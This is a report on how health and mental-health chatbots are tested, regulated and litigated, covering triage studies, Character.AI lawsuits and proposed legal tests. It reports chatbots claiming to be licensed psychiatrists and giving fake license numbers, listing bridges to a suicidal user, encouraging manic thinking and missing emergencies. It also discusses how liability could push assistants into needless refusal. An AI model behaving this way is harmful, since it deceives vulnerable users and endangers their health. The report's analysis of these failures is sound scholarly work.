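Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health product soon after its launch. They wrote 60 patient cases, and three physicians rated the urgency of each one, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The researchers tested 16 versions of each case, changing details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care, and collected 960 responses.

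Four of the cases were clear emergencies. ChatGPT Health wrongly advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of the 64 responses to them (52%). Of these errors, 28 involved an asthma attack and 5 involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. In an additional test with 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it never understated the urgency. It recommended too much care for 65% of the minor cases, but never a visit to an emergency department.

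Race and sex had no significant effect on the advice, but the sample was too small to rule out meaningful differences. In borderline cases, a comment from family or friends playing down the symptoms raised the rate of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still acceptable.

The results on suicide risk were more troubling. ChatGPT Health can display a "Help is available" banner linking to a crisis line. For a patient with suicidal thoughts and a specific method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms. When the researchers added normal blood test results, it appeared in none of the 16, although the danger was the same. Across a wider set of 14 cases, it appeared for four.

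Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues challenged the 52% figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), pointing out that the original test made the product choose one of four letters without asking questions. They ran the same 60 cases in different formats on six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often these models understated the urgency of the four emergency cases.

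| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Urgency understated |
|---|---|---|
| Original test wording | One letter, with an explanation and confidence score | 17% |
| Original test wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

The free-text answers were often better than their scores suggest. For the ketoacidosis case without lab results, the models typically named the likely problem and told the patient to check their glucose and ketones and be seen the same day, or go to the emergency department if the readings were high. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models, also did the scoring, and they often marked this as a 24-to-48-hour recommendation. A physician who reviewed a sample of free-text answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and doubted that the asthma case required an emergency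 visit.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue convincingly that 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. The figure comes from two illnesses, and the result depends heavily on the format of the test. But they did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. Their experiment also did not cover the crisis banner, so it doesn't explain why normal blood tests would make a suicide warning disappear.

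In a later test, in July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) used the chatbots' ordinary websites to put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them. On the 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency 8% of the time, Gemini 16% and Grok 22%. These rates are well below the earlier 52%, but the questions were different, so the comparison can't show how much the models have improved. The researchers also allowed no follow-up questions and deliberately included far more emergencies than the chatbots would normally receive.

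These studies provide fairly clear evidence that the products don't act like wellness tools. When people describe symptoms, the chatbots suggest what might be wrong and how soon to get care. The better answers look even more medical, because they tell a particular patient what to measure and what to do about the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that consumer products work as "de facto triage tools" regardless of their disclaimers.

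Whether triage is part of ChatGPT Health's intended use is a separate question. Martin and Peile, two students writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argue that its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and that FDA should intervene. The test results support their argument only indirectly, because the researchers wrote the prompts and, in the original study, required the product to give a triage level. The best evidence for it is OpenAI's description of the product's purpose, quoted by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which includes recommending "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Because OpenAI advertises help with that decision, it has a weaker claim that users turned a wellness product into a medical one.

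### Replies to people with mental illness

Mental health replies are harder to grade because there is rarely one correct answer. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten guidelines and manuals for therapists and tested whether models could follow some of the basic rules in them. The instructions included a summary of those rules to give the models the best chance.

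In one experiment, researchers described to each model a fictitious person with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles, then asked survey questions such as whether it would be willing to work closely with this person. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time, and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75% of the time. None of the models gave stigmatizing answers about the person with ordinary troubles. The researchers acknowledge that survey answers may not predict how a model treats someone it is talking to.

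The second experiment, which is closer to actual use, tested the models with ten messages written to suggest suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive behavior. In one, a user who has just lost a job asks about tall bridges, and a safe reply would not list any. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models responded appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for a group of 16 human therapists. GPT-4o handled hallucinations well but responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. In one conversation, it urged the user to contact a mental health professional but then named several bridges.

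The researchers also sent the ten messages to five publicly available chatbots: Pi, Serena, Noni from the therapy platform 7 Cups, and the "Therapist" bots on Character.ai and in OpenAI's GPT Store. Only about half of the replies were appropriate. A therapy label did not indicate a safer product. Noni, the only bot on a dedicated therapy platform, scored about 40%. Ten messages per bot are too few to rank them reliably, but as a group they did significantly worse than GPT-4o.

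These failures matter more for FDA's low-risk condition than for intended use. Someone with delusions can download a stress app as easily as anyone else, and FDA's wellness policy does not require the app's maker to test how the app responds to them. But a bad reply doesn't make an app medical, since a chatbot that agrees with a delusion is dangerous partly because it does not act like a therapist.

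*If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025), an article in *npj Digital Medicine*, argues that models with therapy-like functions should be regulated as medical devices. Under that rule, a company could not avoid device law just by calling its therapy chatbot a companion. Regulators would have to decide when kindness becomes therapy, as Illinois already does. The EU would have to change its law to adopt the rule, and the FDA would still need to infer a medical intent.

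Some users report benefits. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of American chatbot users with diagnosed mental health conditions, almost half of whom had used a chatbot for mental health support. More than half of those found it helpful, while 9% encountered harmful or inappropriate responses. In another survey, of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, some people said it had helped them not to act on suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports, and the surveys may have missed people who stopped using a product after a very bad experience. They are still a reason not to judge the products only by their worst replies.

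Moore and colleagues tested models that companies have since replaced, and current models may handle the same messages better. The inconsistent crisis banner in ChatGPT Health is more recent and suggests that recognizing a crisis was still a problem in early 2026.

### Whether people are better off

The Dartmouth trial of Therabot is the best evidence that a generative chatbot can help people with a diagnosis. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) randomly assigned 106 of 210 adults to use Therabot and put the others on a waiting list. Symptoms fell more among Therabot users than among those on the waiting list. Participants said they could trust and communicate with the chatbot about as well as with a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

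Therabot's safeguards were much stronger than those of a typical app. Its developers trained it on carefully selected mental health conversations and used a second model to watch for crises. The researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis from the trial, and clinicians corrected any false medical advice in Therabot's messages. The trial doesn't show how safe Therabot would have been without these safeguards, or how it would affect the kinds of people the researchers excluded.

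Another weakness of the waiting-list comparison is that people who get a new treatment often improve partly because they expect to and because someone is paying attention to them. People on a waiting list get neither benefit. The trial therefore can't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist, or with an app that offers simple breathing exercises. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the researchers distinguish Therabot from companion chatbots, which they say companies have not trained or evaluated for clinical-level symptoms.

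Therabot's developers intended it as a treatment, so its trial doesn't support claims for wellness apps. Honey has no therapeutic effect of its own, so its legal status may depend mainly on the seller's claims, and the trial is relevant to whether the same is true of chatbots. If conversation with a chatbot can reduce the symptoms of depression, FDA would have more reason to consider more than the label.

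Chatbots were less useful in a study of medical decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They asked participants to decide what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was often a search engine.

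When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at deciding what to do and significantly worse at identifying conditions.

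Part of the problem was that users left out important information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely. The chatbots also made mistakes. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers.

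The participants were reading about someone else's symptoms, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own. But the comparison was fair because the control group had the same scenarios. For the legal debate, the study weakens the claim that medical knowledge makes an assistant safe. It also complicates the case for treating these assistants as more dangerous than the alternatives, since people using search engines and their own knowledge chose the wrong action about as often.

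Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 on three models that are now old. They expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether the people using them will make better decisions. The July 2026 test of ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini and Grok can't show whether people will, because its researchers entered carefully screened questions themselves and no patients had to act on the answers.

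## Enforcement and lawsuits over wellness labels

A chatbot sold as a wellness tool or as entertainment may still give users a diagnosis. FDA can act if the product is a medical device, as it did with WHOOP's blood pressure feature. But as of August 2025, it had not acted against any mental health chatbot, according to DLA Piper's *A legislative and enforcement outlook for mental health chatbots* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state officials and injured users can act without proving that a product is a device, though each must prove something else.

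| Who acts | Main law | Is a false claim necessary? | Is an injury necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes for deception, no for unfairness | No for deception; actual or likely injury for unfairness |
| State licensing boards | Medical and therapy licensing laws | No, but a false claim to hold a license makes the case easier | No |
| State attorneys general | Consumer protection laws | Usually | Usually not |
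| Users and families | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | No | Yes |

### The FTC and evidence for health claims

An advertisement is deceptive under the FTC Act if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect the decision to buy or use the product. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead, and fine print rarely corrects a misleading headline. The maker of OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat, for example, could not rely on the denial in its privacy policy to correct the impression given by the word "therapy" in the app's name.

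A health claim can be deceptive even if it later turns out to be true, because the FTC expects companies to have evidence before making the claim. For a claim that a product treats a disease, the FTC usually expects randomized controlled trials. It would expect some proof even for "helps you manage stress", which FDA's wellness policy allows.

The FTC has used this rule against a wellness product before. In 2016, Lumos Labs, which makes the Lumosity brain-training games, paid $2 million to settle charges that it lacked evidence for claims that the games could delay memory loss.

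The FTC treats false claims about AI the same way. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay a total of $930,000. The FTC alleged that they had falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The case did not involve health, but a company that exaggerates what its therapy chatbot can do would face the same kind of charge.

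The FTC's main action on chatbots has been an inquiry it opened in September 2025, when it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and what they do to limit harm to children. It acted under section 6(b), which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. DLA Piper pointed out that such a study could still shape later enforcement.

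Nine months later, the FTC had not published its report. Chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the findings could give lawmakers evidence to replace anecdotes and would inform the agency's enforcement strategy, but he signaled that the agency would be cautious at first. The findings may be of limited use for wellness apps because none of the seven companies is mainly a mental health business and the FTC was particularly interested in children. Companies like Slingshot and Earkick, whose advertising raises the clearest questions about health claims, did not receive orders.

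The FTC has also warned, in a proposed policy statement, that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to satisfy laws in Colorado and elsewhere risk deceiving consumers (Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). When a chatbot says it is not a therapist, as Nevada or Tennessee law requires, the statement is true, so the FTC would struggle to call it deceptive. It is less clear how the policy would apply to a chatbot that withholds accurate health information to avoid meeting a state's definition of therapy.

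Deception law doesn't help much when a company has made no claim. For example, the developer of a general-purpose assistant that agrees with a user's delusion may never have advertised anything about mental health. The FTC could instead argue that the practice is unfair, but it would have to show a substantial injury that users can't reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits don't outweigh. The last part would be hard to prove for an assistant with hundreds of millions of satisfied users.

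### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

Pennsylvania used its medical licensing law. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account on Character.AI and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a character named Emilie, with the description "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By April 17, 2026, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

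The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and practiced for seven years. It said it held a Pennsylvania license, but the license number it gave was not valid.

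On May 1, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, for practicing medicine without a license. The state's Medical Practice Act allows a court to stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was injured. The state wants the court to order the company to stop and is not asking for damages. The suit targets characters "that purport to be health care professionals", according to National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026).

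The company replied that users create the characters and that the characters are fictional, according to Particle News. This is a reasonable defense of the site in general, since most people who chat with a celebrity or cartoon character know it is not real. The defense is weaker for Emilie. A user may have written her description, but the company's language model wrote the fake license number, and it did so for someone who had just described symptoms of depression. The company could answer that the investigator asked leading questions of a character playing a role.

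Pennsylvania asked for a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. AI CERTs reported that Judge Ellen Ceisler scheduled a hearing for May 28 and that the court had issued no temporary order before then. The case was apparently still undecided in October, since state attorneys general were describing it to another court as allegations.

The company could also argue that the First Amendment protects what its characters say, but a recent ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, favors the state. The court upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a New Jersey license before consulting patients there by telemedicine. It found that the rule fit a long tradition of regulating medicine and did not trigger the strictest First Amendment review (Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*). However,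 that case was about real doctors giving real consultations, and Pennsylvania state courts do not have to follow it.

A victory for Pennsylvania would bind only one company. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that journalists at Spotlight PA tried the same approach on other popular companion and role-playing sites. Chatbots on five of them (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave false license numbers. On some sites, the reporter had to write the description that made the chatbot a doctor, so the test shows what the products will do if asked but doesn't measure how often people come across a fake doctor by accident.

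Licensing laws work well against a chatbot that claims to be a licensed professional, but less well against one that gives the same advice without that claim. A state could argue that diagnosing depression is practicing medicine no matter who or what does it, but the law would then also apply to the general-purpose assistants that millions of people ask about their symptoms.

### Texas and the other attorneys general

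In August 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, a tool for building custom chatbots. He suspected the companies of misleadingly marketing both as mental health tools and sent them formal demands for information. Paxton said that chatbots had impersonated licensed professionals, invented qualifications and promised confidentiality, although the companies' terms allowed them to log conversations and use the logs for advertising. Meta replied that it labels its AIs and tells users the AIs are not licensed professionals.

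Paxton's concern about confidentiality is useful because it applies whether or not a conversation counts as therapy. For example, a false promise of privacy is also deceptive in a journaling app.

Texas had investigated Character.AI but had not sued it by October 14, 2026. On that date, state attorneys general told a court that only Kentucky's attorney general had sued the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Kentucky filed its lawsuit in January 2026. Several states had investigated the company and found possible violations, including chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. They had negotiated with the company without reaching an agreement.

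States have since begun suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and its attorney general asked a court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). In October, Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reported that attorneys general in eight states were suing for financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. These suits rely on consumer protection law, and as of October 25 no court had ruled on any of them.

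Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* for the American Enterprise Institute, expects Florida's suit to give other plaintiffs a model and show lawmakers which chatbot behavior they might ban. But the states have concentrated on children in this litigation and given little attention to adults who rely on ChatGPT for a diagnosis.

These cases use older laws, not the AI therapy statutes that states have passed since 2025. It is unclear whether any state has fined a company under those statutes. In Illinois, the regulator can impose a fine only after an administrative hearing, which takes time. Companies may also comply or leave before the state acts, as Slingshot did in Illinois. A lack of fines would therefore be weak evidence that the laws have no effect.

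### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Families have brought the best-known private suits. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She alleged that the app was a defective product that caused his death.

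In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She dismissed only Alphabet and a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court records (Moen, 2026). The ruling allowed Garcia to demand documents and testimony from the companies, but it did not decide whether her allegations were true.

The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so nobody had to prove the claims. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) called the settlement a landmark for cases about harm from AI. On October 15, Garcia dismissed the case permanently. Three other family suits against the company ended the same month. A mother in Texas had brought one of them, and she had told the Senate that she was the second person in the U.S. to bring a product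 liability suit against an AI company (A.F., *Testimony of A.F*, 2025).

The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the court's docket. According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of October 25, 2026.

Character.AI presented itself as entertainment, not as a wellness product, so a rule about health advertising would have been of little use to Garcia in her lawsuit. Product liability law avoids this problem because liability depends on whether a product was dangerously defective, whatever its maker called it.

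### Product or speech

In seeking dismissal, Character Technologies mainly argued that its app is not a product, so product liability law does not apply, and that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words and bars all the claims.

Courts have long separated a product from the ideas in it. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability law to the contents of a guidebook, in a suit by two people who became seriously ill after relying on it to pick wild mushrooms. The court reasoned that liability would discourage people from publishing ideas. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

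A chatbot that explains what depression is resembles the guidebook. One that tells a user, based on her symptoms, whether to go to the emergency room is more like the chart, because she is relying on it for the right answer in a specific situation.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of possible defects were the lack of age verification and of tools for reporting problems. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive information, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

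The company argues for protection on the grounds that listeners have an interest in hearing ideas, whatever produced them. If every harmful sentence could lead to a lawsuit, developers would probably make their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide at all, and some people would lose a conversation that helps them. Opponents argue that a language model picks likely words and has no message of its own. Conway declined to decide the question, so both arguments remain available. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and because the case settled, no appeals court will review it.

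Her distinction helps some plaintiffs more than others. A family could argue that an app was defective because it lacked a working crisis alert. The ChatGPT Health banner, for example, disappeared when researchers added normal blood test results. A user who got a wrong diagnosis has a harder case, because the mistake is in what the chatbot said.

Cases against OpenAI may test this. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Medical device review exists to prevent this kind of harm, which has no obvious connection to missing age checks. In another suit, a man with bipolar disorder says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s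 suicide attempt*). A Canadian mother has sued over her daughter's suicide.

Companies use their terms of service as a defense in these cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI responded that his misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to his death, and cited terms that bar people from using it for self-harm. This defense may persuade some juries, but product liability law generally requires manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI knows that people in distress use ChatGPT.

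### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut the platform down if it could not find a suitable buyer. Bankruptcy normally freezes private lawsuits against a company, but states can usually continue cases that enforce public safety laws. Pennsylvania is in a good position to continue its case because it is seeking a court order rather than money.

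Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the bankruptcy court, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They wanted any buyer to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and to add crisis safeguards. They also wanted all users to be able to delete their data before a sale. The company had already ended open-ended chats for users under 18, but the states objected that this was voluntary and a buyer could reverse it.

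In November, the Oregon Department of Justice announced in *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) that the court had appointed an independent monitor to review the proposed sale of users' conversations and personal information. The data includes what users have told the chatbots about their mental health. A therapist's notes would have legal protection in such a sale, but an entertainment company's chat logs have much less.

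On December 2, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the platform, its brand and its AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Chief executive Colin Adams said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the new owner is committed to upholding safety standards. The company did not say in that announcement whether the new owner had accepted the states' condition about fake therapists. If not, Pennsylvania may have to add the new owner to its lawsuit.

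### Harm that nobody reports

FDA's rules on reporting injuries don't cover wellness products. Someone who is reassured by a chatbot and sees a doctor three months too late may never connect the two. Even if she does, she would have to prove that she would have gone sooner without the chatbot, which is hard.

Regulators can look for problems without waiting for a complaint. Pennsylvania's investigator found the chatbot Emilie by posing as a patient, and the FTC can order companies to hand over internal records. Pennsylvania also has an online form, pa.gov/ReportABot, for reporting chatbots that behave unlawfully, but people who haven't noticed a problem, such as someone who believes Emilie is a psychiatrist, have no reason to fill it in.

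An investigator posing as a patient can establish what a chatbot says, but not what happened to the people who believed it. The companies' chat logs are better evidence of that, although they usually end before the user sees a doctor. The FTC's orders covered how the seven companies process what users type and generate replies, so its report could provide some of this evidence, at least for companion chatbots.

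## Tests that could work for general-purpose assistants

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder asks a general-purpose assistant how to fall asleep earlier. After some advice about caffeine and screens, she mentions that she takes lithium, a mood stabilizer, has felt well for a year and would like to stop taking it. Stopping lithium suddenly raises the risk of manic relapse and suicide, and a psychiatrist would want to discuss the decision with her in person. Her sleep question is an ordinary wellness matter, but she raised both topics in the same conversation with a product that has a single label.

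Device law handles this badly because it assigns a purpose to a product or a separable function, and the company didn't build a lithium function. Companies that accept device status still face this problem. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that EU rules expect a manufacturer to define, estimate and control a device's risks, but that a general model adapted to one medical task keeps abilities that don't fit this process.

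In April 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) wrote to three congressional caucuses about chatbots in mental health care. The AMA said current rules were not designed for tools that can shift from casual conversation to therapeutic guidance within one interaction, Healthcare Dive reported. MD Psych Foundation's *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care* says the AMA wants to close the loophole for companies that deny any medical purpose.

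The argument for calling the wellness exemption a loophole is that a maker's stated purpose no longer reliably identifies low-risk software. A calorie counter can only count calories, but an assistant's stated purpose predicts little about how it will answer the next question.

### Books and search engines

The usual reply is that books and search engines answer health questions too, and nobody treats them as devices. A drug handbook explains how to taper off lithium, and a search engine will find the page. FDA's policy on device software lists searchable electronic medical textbooks among the products that are not devices. If an assistant gave the handbook's explanation word for word, it would be hard to explain why only the assistant needed a regulator's permission.

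*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Martin and Peile, Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) contrasts ChatGPT Health with WebMD, a website of medical articles. ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to records the user has uploaded, so people are likely to take those answers as sound applications of medical knowledge to their own case. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar shift among researchers, who are coming to see chatbots more as tools that may influence clinical decisions and less as health textbooks.

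A handbook or a search engine leaves each reader to work out which information applies to her, while an assistant does that work and usually gives one answer. But it is not clear that this makes the assistant more dangerous. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people using chatbots chose the wrong course of action about as often as people who mostly used search engines. Search engines now also display AI-written answers above their links, so the two products are becoming more alike.

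The comparison with a book also gives a reason to expect more of an assistant, because an assistant can sometimes notice that its user has become suicidal, which a book can't do.

The book comparison shows that answering health questions doesn't by itself make a product medical, but it doesn't show that a personal answer should be treated like a printed page. Lawyers, doctors and researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish the two.

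### The maker's claims

Under the existing approach, a product is medical mainly if its maker says it is. *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, defends this approach. On this view, the apps Rejoyn and DaylightRx are devices and should meet a higher standard because they are marketed as treatments for diagnosed conditions, while Ash and Wysa should stay outside device law because they make no such claims.

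The test is cheap to apply because a company only has to read its own advertisements, app store listing and terms, and FDA, the FTC or a state can check the same words later. The low cost matters to small firms. According to Reason, FDA's registration fee alone is $11,423 a year, before the cost of performance paperwork, risk management and reports after launch. The test also raises the fewest free speech problems, since misleading advertising has little constitutional protection in the United States.

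But a company can pass the test by editing a sentence, and the test misses the lithium question because no advertisement mentions lithium. Some of Reason's own evidence shows that a label may reveal little about a product. The article cites a 51% drop in depressive symptoms among Therabot users as a reason to leave wellness chatbots alone, but Therabot's developers built and tested it as a treatment.

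A test based on medical claims works only if someone enforces it, even when the claim is obvious. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, examined a Hong Kong company's blood pressure app, which had an estimated 5 million downloads. The app offered an "AI Doctor", running on GPT-4, in five specialist personas, and charged users credits for each message. When a tester told the "internist" about chest pain, breathlessness, anxiety and nausea after a long flight, it suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise, without mentioning a possible blood clot in the lung.

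Freyer and colleagues concluded that the app was a device because of its claimed medical purpose. Neither it nor any of the other health apps they listed had approval as a device. They want app stores to meet their existing legal duty to keep unsafe medical apps out. Store reviewers could do this with a claims test, since they can see the words "AI Doctor" without reading any conversations.

### What the answer does

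The AMA's letter said that regulatory status "should be based on the function of the technology". Henry's *AI chatbots and mental health* reports that the AMA wants Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions, which includes telling someone she has depression or recommending a medication. According to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026), FDA review would begin when a chatbot's outputs function as clinical care rather than general information.

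*Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep*, an evaluation of customized health GPTs, notes that device rules may apply to tools that give diagnostic advice or directly influence patients' decisions. The Austrian law firm DORDA goes further in *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*, saying that a chatbot that analyzes symptoms or suggests diagnoses is already a device in the EU, however its maker markets it. That overstates current law, which defines intended purpose through the manufacturer's own materials, but it clearly states what a function test would do.

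Testers could apply this test with scripted questions, so nobody would need to read users' private conversations. They would mark whether each reply named a condition or recommended a treatment. Some replies would be hard to mark. According to the MHRA, the British regulator, delegates at its workshop could not tell from current rules whether saying that a user is anemic counts as diagnosis when saying that she has low iron might not. A patient would probably do the same thing after hearing either statement. Developers could exploit this ambiguity by training a model to describe "what people with these symptoms often have".

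The test also treats good and bad answers alike. "Don't stop lithium suddenly, and call your prescriber this week" is a treatment recommendation, and it is what the woman with bipolar disorder needs to hear. If the law banned such replies, the safest choice for developers would be to make the assistant refuse, which would hurt people without a doctor most. The AMA says well-designed tools could help these people, so its proposed ban may be stricter than its aims require. Requiring review would do less harm than a ban, but reviewers would still have to decide how to handle an assistant that answers questions on every subject.

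A function test is also the test most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge in the US, because the government would be regulating a product based on the content of its output. The judge in Garcia's case declined to decide whether chatbot output is speech, and in 2018 the Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection. A state would reply that states have always decided who may diagnose patients. Courts have not settled which argument wins when a machine gives the diagnosis and the company denies practicing medicine.

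### How directive the answer is, and how bad an error would be

The grid in FDA's August 2026 discussion paper combines these two questions, but only for products that are already devices. Covington points out that FDA has not explained how the grid relates to its three device classes or how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring.

The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, proposes using a similar grid to decide when AI needs a license. Its model state law, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), sorts AI into four roles. Informational AI suggests no specific action, and advisory AI offers options or possible diagnoses for a person to weigh. Supervised AI carries out care while a clinician can intervene, and fully autonomous AI acts alone. The model law also classifies the patient's condition as preventive, chronic or non-critical, or critical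 and time-sensitive. Informational AI never needs a license, and fully autonomous AI always does. Advisory AI needs one only for critical conditions, and only if people rely on it in place of independent judgment.

DORDA's version suits chatbots better because it includes how personal the recommendation is and how likely the user is to act on it. Developers would probably score their own products, and regulators would check the scores against test conversations.

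A grid is more proportionate than a function test. It puts almost no restrictions on sleep tips and ranks advice on stopping lithium near the top of the scale, without making it illegal to give a correct answer. But a company could try to lower its score by presenting a recommendation as a list of options.

Grids work poorly when plain information is dangerous. In Moore and colleagues' study, a language model gave a distressed user a list of tall bridges. The list contains no recommendation, so it would count as informational, and the Cicero model exempts informational AI whatever the user's condition.

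The seriousness of an error can also depend on facts that the user hasn't mentioned. Rest and light exercise are fine for a tired traveler but could be fatal for someone with a clot in the lung. The Cicero model sensibly bases the assessment of the condition on the information reasonably available at the time, so a developer could not excuse the jet lag answer, because the tester had described the chest pain and the flight. The developer could excuse a harmless-sounding answer to "can I skip tonight's pill?" if the user never named the pill, although a careful assistant would have asked which one it was.

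### Known or foreseeable use

Martin and Peile would take into account how customers actually use a product. They argue that FDA can consider what a company knows about that use along with the product's design, and that a lack of guardrails against self-diagnosis is a design choice. The Cicero model also covers services "reasonably used" for clinical functions, however they are marketed.

The evidence only weakly supports their argument as a reading of current law. The glove maker in FDA's precedent had a single medical customer, while most people who use a general-purpose assistant want help with something other than their health. Failing to prevent a use is also different from intending it. The argument is stronger as a proposal for new law. Stanford HAI (2025), a comment to FDA from scholars at Stanford and two other universities, cites a survey in which 24% of 2,000 American adults had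 used language models for mental health purposes. A legislature could reasonably decide that use on this scale creates responsibilities.

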